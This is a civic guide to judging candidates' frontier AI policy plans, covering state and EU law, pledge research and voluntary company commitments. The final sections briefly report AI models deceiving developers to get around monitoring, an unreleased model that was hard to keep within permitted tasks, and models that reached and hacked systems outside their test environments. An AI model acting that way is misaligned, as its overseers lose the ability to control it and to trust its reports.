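# How to assess a candidate's AI policy platform: what a serious plan for frontier AI risk contains

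## What frontier AI risk is, and what elected officials can do about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that use a model to carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models and is large enough to be covered by the laws written for them. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have passed such laws since 2024, and candidates for office now publish their own plans. Some plans would tighten the rules, while others would reduce them or replace them with one light national standard. Judging a plan requires some knowledge of the dangers, the powers of the office the candidate is seeking, and existing law.

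### The risks, and the dispute over their size

State laws offer a usable definition of the risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings, and divides the dangers into malicious uses and malfunctions. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopted the same thresholds in 2026.

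Misuse, the easiest of these risks to picture, occurs when a model gives someone with bad intentions help they could not otherwise get. The three state laws cover expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but not information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. They cover a cyberattack only if a model conducts it with no meaningful human oversight, which is narrower than most voters would guess. Read literally, the laws may not cover a criminal who directs each step of a break-in with a model's help, so a candidate who promises to "stop AI hacking" should say which kind of attack they mean.

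Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. This is the least familiar of the risks, though incidents involving AI agents in 2026 drew public attention to it. The state laws list "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a route to catastrophe. They also require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

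AI can cause a serious accident without a malicious user or a disobedient model. An AI agent that manages drug orders for a chain of hospitals could make the same mistake at every site. The state definitions of catastrophic risk fit this case badly because they cover harm only if it comes through a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or a loss of control. European law is broader. Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties for models with "systemic risk", a term that includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

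Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Yann LeCun, the third winner, has long dismissed the fear that AI will escape human control and take over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people will have time to notice failures and correct them. They do not deny that people will misuse AI, but they would focus most defences on the likely targets of attacks, for instance by better protecting computer networks, because a model often lacks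 the context to determine how its output will be used.

Much of this disagreement depends on timing. If a dangerous ability can appear inside a laboratory and do great harm before the rest of society has adapted, rules on developers are very useful. If harms show up gradually and in the open, ordinary regulation and better defences may be enough, and heavy rules on developers could do more harm than they prevent. A second dispute, over what government should do, is partly separate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that there are core concerns to address and favours light-touch regulation that does not sacrifice innovation. A candidate can therefore take the risks seriously and still want few new rules. The platform should make clear which of the two questions the candidate is answering.

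### Which office holds which lever

Congress has the widest reach because a federal statute can bind every developer in the country and create and fund an agency. Congress can also override state laws on the same matter, a power known as preemption. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft in June 2026 that would use that power for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

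A federal bill's reach matters only if the bill has the votes to pass. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only one with a plausible chance before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. The new Congress may be more willing to act, but Londono points out that its bills will have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, though a federal standard could follow. When a House candidate promises to "pass" a law, it therefore makes sense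 to ask which bill they mean, who would co-sponsor it, and what happens if the president refuses to sign it.

A president can act faster but has narrower powers. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and the next president can revoke them. The executive branch administers export controls on advanced chips. The president also appoints agency heads and negotiates treaties, though treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order targeting state AI regulation, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

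Federal purchasing is a less obvious way for a president to influence frontier developers. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A president could use such contracts to require more of a company than California does, or to exempt it from some of the state's requirements.

State governments have done most of the lawmaking on frontier AI in the United States, and governors have shaped it as much as legislatures have. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill than the later SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened an expert group to develop a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53 the following year. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act but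 attached a memorandum complaining that the bill's broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity". The legislature had already agreed to changes that brought the act close to California's, and Hochul signed them in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A governor's power after a law has passed varies by state. New York's act set up an office inside the Department of Financial Services and gave the department broad authority to write rules, so a candidate for governor there could promise a stricter rule and deliver it without a new vote, within the limits of the act. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's key definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Attorneys general in California, New York and Illinois bring the court cases for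 breaches of the main duties, so a promise to enforce the law vigorously means most from a candidate for that office.

A state's promise may never take effect without funding. SB 53 also provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that part of the act does not take effect until the Legislature appropriates money for it. New York and Illinois instead fund their new duties by charging large developers for the cost of running the law.

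Mayors and city councils have the least power over frontier AI. They can decide through zoning where a data centre may go, and they can set conditions on the AI systems their city buys. Two of the three state laws limit local regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois act goes further and makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State".

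### The same promise from different candidates

Almost any platform could promise that "independent experts will test the most powerful AI models before release," but the meaning of that promise depends on the office. A candidate for Congress who makes it is proposing a statute, and the proposal is serious if the candidate can point to a bill, an agency to run the tests and a budget. A presidential candidate could mean an order telling federal agencies to buy only models that have passed such tests. The order would have a real but partial effect, since a general duty on private companies needs a basis in a statute.

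A candidate for the California Legislature could carry out the promise by amending SB 53. The act now requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not require the developer to use any. A candidate for governor of Illinois would have to explain how the promise differs from the yearly independent audit that state law will require from 2028. A good answer is that the audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, and the company can release a model before the audit is complete.

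The sentence would mean almost nothing as a rule for companies if it came from a candidate for mayor of Chicago. That candidate could instead promise that the city will buy no AI system without an independent test report, which is a smaller commitment but entirely within the city's power.

### The law already in place

Four laws set the baseline as of December 2026. All of them use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to help determine what they cover. The table takes the European duties from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which explains how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The start dates for California and New York come from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) and the codified text in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

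| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish a detailed safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; file a disclosure statement with the state | 1 January 2027 |
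| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any company placing such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based; extra duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; for systemic-risk models, also test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | 2 August 2025; models already on the market by 2 August 2027 |

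A legal duty can begin well before anyone can enforce it. European developers' obligations started in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office began enforcing them only a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A candidate who gives a single date for a new law may be leaving out a similar delay.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state acts as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. A candidate in Ohio who promises to make AI companies publish their safety plans is therefore offering something that is largely on its way already. An Ohio law could still give the state's attorney general power to sue and require that a state office receive the incident reports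 directly.

A promise should be judged by what it adds to this baseline. The three state laws have each large developer write its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, and then hold the developer to it. None of them sets a level of safety that a model must reach, and a developer may publish its risk assessment when it releases the model. A plan changes what companies have to do if it sets a minimum standard, requires the risk assessment some weeks before release, or extends the duties to smaller developers, whose models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, as the California Legislature conceded in SB 53.

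The same test applies to candidates who want less regulation. "One national standard instead of fifty" isn't a definite proposal until the candidate says what the standard would contain, because preemption removes state duties whether or not anything replaces them. California and New York already let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of state incident reporting. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal law without audits would therefore leave the Illinois audit requirement in force unless Congress expressly overrode it or a court found the two laws in conflict. A candidate who supports such a law should be able to say whether they intend to end those audits.

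## How to tell a concrete promise from a vague one

A platform can add to existing law only if it commits the candidate to something. Political scientists have had to define what a promise is in order to count how many promises politicians keep.

### What counts as a pledge

The Comparative Pledges Project, a research network that studies campaign promises across countries, counts a statement as a pledge if it commits a party to one specific action or outcome, and if an outsider could later gather evidence to argue that it did or did not happen. Terry Royed helped establish this approach with a 1996 comparison of Britain under Thatcher and the United States under Reagan. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed et al., 2017) later tracked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries.

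A concrete promise is one that evidence could show was kept or broken, however firmly it is worded. In a manuscript of the same study, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) accepted mild wording such as "we support" or "we favor", provided the support was unequivocal. They rejected "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric, because no evidence could settle whether a government had done it. By this rule, "I favour making AI companies report serious incidents to the state within three days" is a pledge and "I will fight to keep Big Tech honest" is not, although its verb is stronger.

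Trained readers still disagree about borderline cases. Nine of the researchers separately marked up part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto and found 99 pledges between them. On average, any two readers had 74 percent of the 99 in common. Agreement rose to 93 percent when seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges fully, partly or not at all, though all seven worked from the same file of evidence. Deciding whether a sentence promises anything definite seems to be harder than deciding whether a promise was kept. Candidates can make the first decision easier by wording their promises more clearly.

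### How often parties keep their pledges

Governing parties keep more of their promises than the public expects. Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. In the manuscript, which covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns, governing parties at least partly kept 59 percent of theirs. British governments, which all ruled alone with a majority, reached 86 percent. In the published article, which covers slightly more campaigns, the figure for the US president's party is over 60 percent. These figures are generous in that a party that promised a large tax cut and delivered a small one would get credit.

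For a party in a majority coalition, the odds of keeping a given pledge were about a third of those for a party that governed alone with a majority. Within coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if a partner had made a similar promise. Economic growth and a longer time in government also raised the odds, while parties new to government had lower odds. Control of the ministry responsible for the policy made no clear difference.

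The United States is hard to compare with the other countries because it was the only presidential system in the sample. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the odds that a pledge was fulfilled there were well under half of those elsewhere. Single-party governments without a legislative majority, a group that includes American presidents facing an opposition Congress, did about as well as those with one. That is mildly encouraging for a candidate who expects divided government, but the average covers pledges of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the chances of a contested AI bill. It also covers only parties that won the executive, so it doesn't predict what one new member of the House could achieve.

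It is easier to keep a promise to leave things as they are than a promise to change them. Parties at least partly kept 89 percent of their promises to leave things as they were. A candidate who vows to oppose any federal licence for AI models therefore has an easier promise to keep than one who vows to create it. Anyone comparing their records a few years later should allow for that.

A testable promise can also have little chance of being kept. Thomson and colleagues note that Republican platforms regularly pledged a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress. Such a pledge can show key supporters where a party stands, or give it something to trade away in negotiations. Other promises fail because the politician doesn't control the result. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) gives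 the example of a British prime minister who vowed to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". EU rules on free movement, employers' demand for migrant labour and global shocks kept the numbers high. Similarly, anyone could check a candidate's promise that no AI system will cause a disaster during their term, but the candidate would have only limited control over whether one happened.

### Why candidates stay vague

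*The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972) gives the standard explanation, which treats a vague platform as a lottery. Voters do not know which policy they will get, but they have a sense of how likely each possibility is. They work out how satisfied they would be with each policy, average those values weighted by likelihood, and compare the result with what a precise candidate offers.

An invented scale shows how this can favour vagueness. Suppose AI policy runs from 0 (no rules on developers) to 10 (a government licence for every frontier model). The incumbent's voting record puts them at 5. The challenger promises "sensible AI rules", which voters read as equally likely to mean 2 or 8, an average of 5. A voter whose ideal is 8 can choose the incumbent, who is certain to be 3 points away, or the challenger, who is equally likely to be 0 or 6 points away.

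The voter's choice depends on how quickly dissatisfaction grows as the gap widens. If it grows in proportion to the gap, the two candidates are equally appealing. If it grows with the square of the gap, the voter's average dissatisfaction is 18 with the challenger and 9 with the incumbent, so the voter, whom economists would call risk averse, stays with the incumbent. If it grows only with the square root of the gap, the averages are about 1.2 and 1.7, and the voter gambles on the challenger. The same calculation applies to a voter whose ideal is 2, so one vague phrase can win over people who want opposite things. Voters at 5 have no reason to gamble, since the incumbent already offers what they want.

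The explanation works only if many voters like taking risks, and Callander and Wilson object that the evidence shows voters are somewhat risk averse on average. Observing real campaigns doesn't settle the question, because candidates are vaguest with audiences who won't mind, and voters learn most about candidates they already like.

In a survey experiment for *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Tomz and Van Houweling asked 1,001 American adults in August 2007 to place themselves on a seven-point scale from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. Respondents then chose between a candidate who named one point on the scale and a candidate whose position covered three, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much. Half saw candidates labelled with letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

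Across all the match-ups, respondents picked the vague candidate half the time, so vagueness did not hurt candidates on average. When a respondent stood midway between the two candidates, more than 60 percent preferred the vague one. But when the two candidates had the same central position and no party label, only 32 percent chose the vague one. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that respondents may have seen this set-up, in which clarity was the only difference, as a criticism of the vague candidate.

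Party loyalty made vagueness even safer for candidates. The experiment also compared the same person's choices when a candidate was precise and when that candidate was vague. Being vague gained a candidate 5.3 percentage points among members of their own party and did not lose the candidate support overall among members of the other. Respondents tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, and they did not assume the worst of a vague opponent. However, only a few people account for the gain within the candidate's own party. Of the 114 cases used to calculate it, seven moved towards the vague candidate and one moved away.

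Gambling and wishful thinking don't fully explain why some voters choose vague candidates. When choosing between unlabelled candidates, respondents picked the vague one a quarter of the time even when the precise one held exactly their own position. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that voters may also value flexibility. Candidates often leave themselves that flexibility. In the 2007–2008 presidential and vice-presidential debates, fewer than half of the 429 statements about future tax policy took a single position on a comparable scale.

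AI policy is much less familiar to voters than government spending, so fewer of them are likely to have a settled view on it. In the match-ups without party labels, respondents who were extremely sure of their own position were about nine points less likely to choose the vague candidate, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. If the same pattern holds for AI, candidates have even less reason to be specific about it.

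Later results are more mixed. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, repeated the test in another country and again found voters indifferent to an imprecise position when they could see the range it covered. They were less likely to support it when they could not tell the range, which Tiemann tested with written descriptions modelled on media coverage. Most people probably learn about AI platforms in conditions closer to the second. Tiemann also describes a 2023 experiment by Nasr with 22,000 people in 14 European countries, in which the effect depended on how the statement was unclear and on the political context, and unclear statements could still win votes in many settings.

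Vagueness helped less in a test with a real politician. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* examined Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential race. Her vagueness gave her little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents.

Detailed promises seem to matter more when someone shows them to voters. In *Making Policies Matter*, Cruz, Keefer and colleagues (2024) distributed candidates' policy promises before mayoral elections in the Philippines. Voters who received them were more likely to choose a candidate close to their own views. Those who learned what an incumbent had promised last time were more likely to support one who had kept those promises. Philippine mayoral races differ greatly from American AI policy, but the finding suggests a role for journalists, debate moderators and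 the groups that publish scorecards. Someone has to ask for detail because candidates have little reason to volunteer it.

### Seven questions and a worked example

Seven questions cover most of what a reader needs to judge whether a promise is concrete: who must act, what they must do, which systems the rule covers, what the deadline is, how someone will check compliance, what happens after a breach, and what legal authority and money support the plan. The idea that a promise should name a specific action that leaves evidence comes from pledge research. The rest comes from regulatory practice, since a law on frontier AI has to settle whom it binds, when its duties start and who enforces them. The seven questions are a reading aid and, unlike the pledge criterion, have not been tested for reliability.

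A candidate for the US Senate in 2028 might write "we will make sure AI is safe" on their website. No evidence could settle whether AI is safe, so the candidate needs to promise an action instead of that outcome.

The first detail to check is who must act. "We" could mean Congress, a federal agency or the companies, and if the candidate does not choose, each can later blame the others. The candidate chooses developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold the state laws already use for their heavier duties.

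The candidate wants a third-party evaluator, meaning a tester employed by neither the developer nor the government, to check each of these companies' new models before release. The tests would check whether the model gives serious help with biological weapons or tries to evade human control, and the results would go to the Commerce Department. If the promise didn't specify what companies must do, a company could claim to have met it by publishing a page of principles.

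A candidate who makes a concrete promise specifies what the rule would cover, such as models trained with more than 10^26 operations and the agents that developers build on them. If the candidate doesn't specify the coverage, large firms may fear that the rule covers every customer-service chatbot they run, while safety groups assume that it covers every dangerous model. Both could still support the candidate because of the same promise, though one would be mistaken about what it covers.

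The plan needs deadlines for both the candidate and AI companies. The candidate promises to introduce the bill by 1 May 2029, and voters can hold a senator to that whatever Congress does next. The bill would require companies to submit test results 30 days before releasing a model, starting one year after the bill becomes law. Without the 30 days, a company could submit its results on the day of release, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

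Someone also has to check the test results. Under the plan, the Commerce Department may repeat any test on the model and must publish a summary within 90 days of receiving the results. If the candidate drops this part, the public has to trust an evaluator whom the developer chose and paid.

A developer that releases a model without submitting results would pay $10 million for every week the model stays on the market. The figure is arbitrary, but stating one lets a reader compare the penalty with what the company might earn by releasing early. A duty to submit results is hard to distinguish from a voluntary commitment if there is no consequence for breaking it.

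That leaves authority and money. The department could not force a company to hand over a model on the strength of a senator's promise, so the plan needs a new federal statute. It also needs testers on the payroll, and the candidate proposes a fee on the covered developers, as New York and Illinois have done. Without the money, the department would receive reports that nobody had time to read. The finished pledge looks like this:

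> By 1 May 2029 I will introduce a bill requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to have independent evaluators test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the agents they build on it. The tests will check whether these systems help with biological weapons or evade human control. Developers will send the results to the Commerce Department 30 days before release, starting one year after the bill becomes law. The department may repeat the tests and will publish a summary within 90 days. A developer that releases a model without submitting results will pay $10 million a week. A fee on these developers will raise $40 million a year to pay for the work.

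The pledge still fits on a leaflet. In May 2029 anyone can look up whether the senator introduced the bill, and if Congress passes it, they can check the rest of the pledge. It is also much easier to attack than a promise to make AI safe, because it contains specifics that people can dispute. An opponent can argue that 30 days is too long, that there are too few qualified evaluators, or that customers will end up paying the fee.

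The same questions apply to a candidate who wants less regulation. A candidate who promises "I will vote against any federal licence for AI models" has specified who will act and what they will do. Voters can check the roll-call record, and the promise needs no agency or budget. To make "I will free American innovators from red tape" as concrete, the candidate would have to say which duties they would remove, for which companies and from what date, and whether anything would replace them.

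### Objections to asking for detail

A number in a platform can look more scientific than it is. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model below the 10^26 threshold, so the senator's pledge might be out of date before the bill got a hearing. A candidate who left the number out because they foresaw this would have a respectable reason for being vague.

The candidate can keep that flexibility and still be specific by explaining what the threshold is for and who may change it. The candidate could promise a yearly review in which, as in California, an agency recommends changes and legislators decide. Voters would then know that the threshold may change and who is responsible if it doesn't.

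A plan can leave details to an agency as long as it says who will decide them, under what standard and by what date. Good laws often delegate on purpose, because agencies employ specialists and can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. New York's RAISE Act allows for this, and it would be a mistake to mark such a law down just because it leaves some questions open.

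"Experts will set the rules" names no responsible agency, standard or deadline. A more concrete promise would be that the Commerce Department will decide by 1 July 2030 which models need testing, and that its list must include any model that could seriously help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon. This promise contains no technical threshold, but voters would know who is responsible, a court would have a standard for judging the list, and anyone could see whether the department missed the deadline. A careful drafter would also include a fallback, such as a threshold of 10^26 training operations that applies until the department replaces it. Otherwise, an agency whose leaders dislike the law could defeat it by doing nothing.

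The most serious objection is that a detailed plan can still be bad. A bill could address all seven questions and still give the largest developers most of the seats on a licensing board. It could devote its whole budget to testing for the wrong danger, or set a fee that only the richest companies can afford. Length doesn't make a plan concrete, since a candidate can write forty pages about AI's benefits and dangers and include only two pledges.

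Asking these questions can reveal a candidate's choices early enough for people to argue about them. Once the candidate names a fee, an economist can estimate its cost and a small developer can work out whether it would have to pay. If the candidate says only that AI will be safe, that argument has to wait until after the election, when voters have less say in it. Asking the questions doesn't settle whether a plan is wise, and a voter who dislikes its aims has no reason to support it just because it is precise.

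## What voluntary company commitments have delivered

A candidate who wants no new law can still offer a plan for frontier AI if companies keep their voluntary safety commitments, which are not legally binding. Frontier developers have been making these commitments to governments since 2023, so there is now a record of how well they keep them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, and to report publicly what the models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. Other commitments covered labelling AI-generated content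 and sharing information about risks. Several of the eight commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the document set no penalty for breaking them.

The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

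*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve published frameworks. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the Paris deadline. It said a revised version would follow within three months, but took about six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google said it had kept them. The two sides could disagree because the commitments set no deadline for reporting after a release.

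### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

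A zero meant the company had shown no public evidence of keeping the promise. Its security might still have been excellent, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. But voters can't tell such a company from one that did nothing, and the White House commitments didn't assign any outsider to check.

The companies agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but a published framework can still be weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries and gave them scores between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, which means much of the improvement they wanted required no new methods. Almost no company specified which model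 abilities would make it pause development, although this was a central part of the Seoul commitment.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than today's. The panel graded companies on what it thought they should do, whether or not they had promised it, so a low grade is weaker evidence of a broken promise than a low score from Wang and colleagues.

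### The White House accord of September 2026

Donald Trump's administration has also relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies may submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the order closely resembled a Biden-era requirement that the administration had revoked. A White House meeting with the main AI companies in August produced another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the rules private. Outsiders therefore had no way to judge whether anyone followed them.

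The third arrangement was public. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed what the White House called the Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The page they signed is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, were not among the six.

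webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which asks each company to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
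2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They committed to the four layers whether or not these become law, though the text says it may make sense to turn them into law "over time".

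Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirement and names no public body to enforce it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The accord also sets no deadline, so a company could wait until 2029 to hire its first outside evaluator and still say it had kept its word.

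Even a company that adopts all four layers promptly might not become much safer. The outside evaluator decides whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so a developer could pass with weak controls as long as they worked as designed. At Meta, a board committee could also find it hard to overrule Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

The accord goes further than California's SB 53 on outside assessors, which that law leaves optional. Its signatories disagreed about how much it settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

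### The bill that one senator stopped

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would require developers to test new AI models for safety before releasing them, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

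The objection shows little about how much support the bill had, since unanimous consent would have failed even with 99 senators in favour. An ordinary vote was still possible, but Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. A few days later, Hawaii's senior senator, Brian Schatz, argued in an interview with Grube (2026), *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that Congress needed to set rules before something "horrifying" happened. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, so a candidate who supports Warner's bill would have to promise to reintroduce it or vote for a successor.

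Warner had introduced a separate bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises its duties and fines, and the definition of a frontier model comes from the bill's text, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The table compares the accord with both bills on the seven questions for judging a promise. The July bill's figures do not apply to the September bill.

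| Question | White House accord | Warner's bills |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The six companies that signed | AI developers, whether or not they agree |
| What must they do? | Set up the four layers of controls and audits | September bill: test new models for safety. July bill: register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) their weights and technical details |
| Which systems? | Frontier models | September bill: new AI models. July bill: models that perform, or could be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety |
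| By when? | No date | September bill: before release. July bill: at least 21 days before the model goes on the market |
| Who checks? | An evaluator the company can choose | July bill: the NSA, which would also run a test facility |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | July bill: a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available |
| What authority and money? | The signatures; companies pay for their own controls | A federal statute, if Congress passes one; the NSA's work would need public money |

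The bills' main advantage over the accord is that they would cover companies that refuse to sign anything. The July bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, while the state laws use training compute. The capability definition would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power, but a company and the government could disagree about whether a model qualifies.

The accord applied as soon as the companies signed it, whereas neither bill has yet required anyone to test a model. A candidate who prefers the accord can fairly point this out, and can make that preference more concrete by saying when each company should name its evaluator and what the evaluator should publish.

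### Do companies obey their own rules?

The day before the White House meeting, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal account that the model showed more deception and was hard to keep within the tasks it had permission to do. No federal law required such a test. OpenAI gave up a planned release of its flagship product in a fiercely competitive market, which is good evidence that a company's internal rules can sometimes constrain it.

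It is weaker evidence that such rules will bind reliably. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure, so outsiders could not have known if it had released the model despite a failure. The decision also came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. Basu describes a New York Times report from 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If both accounts are right, OpenAI ignored its safety staff early in the year and listened to them in September, when it was under public scrutiny.

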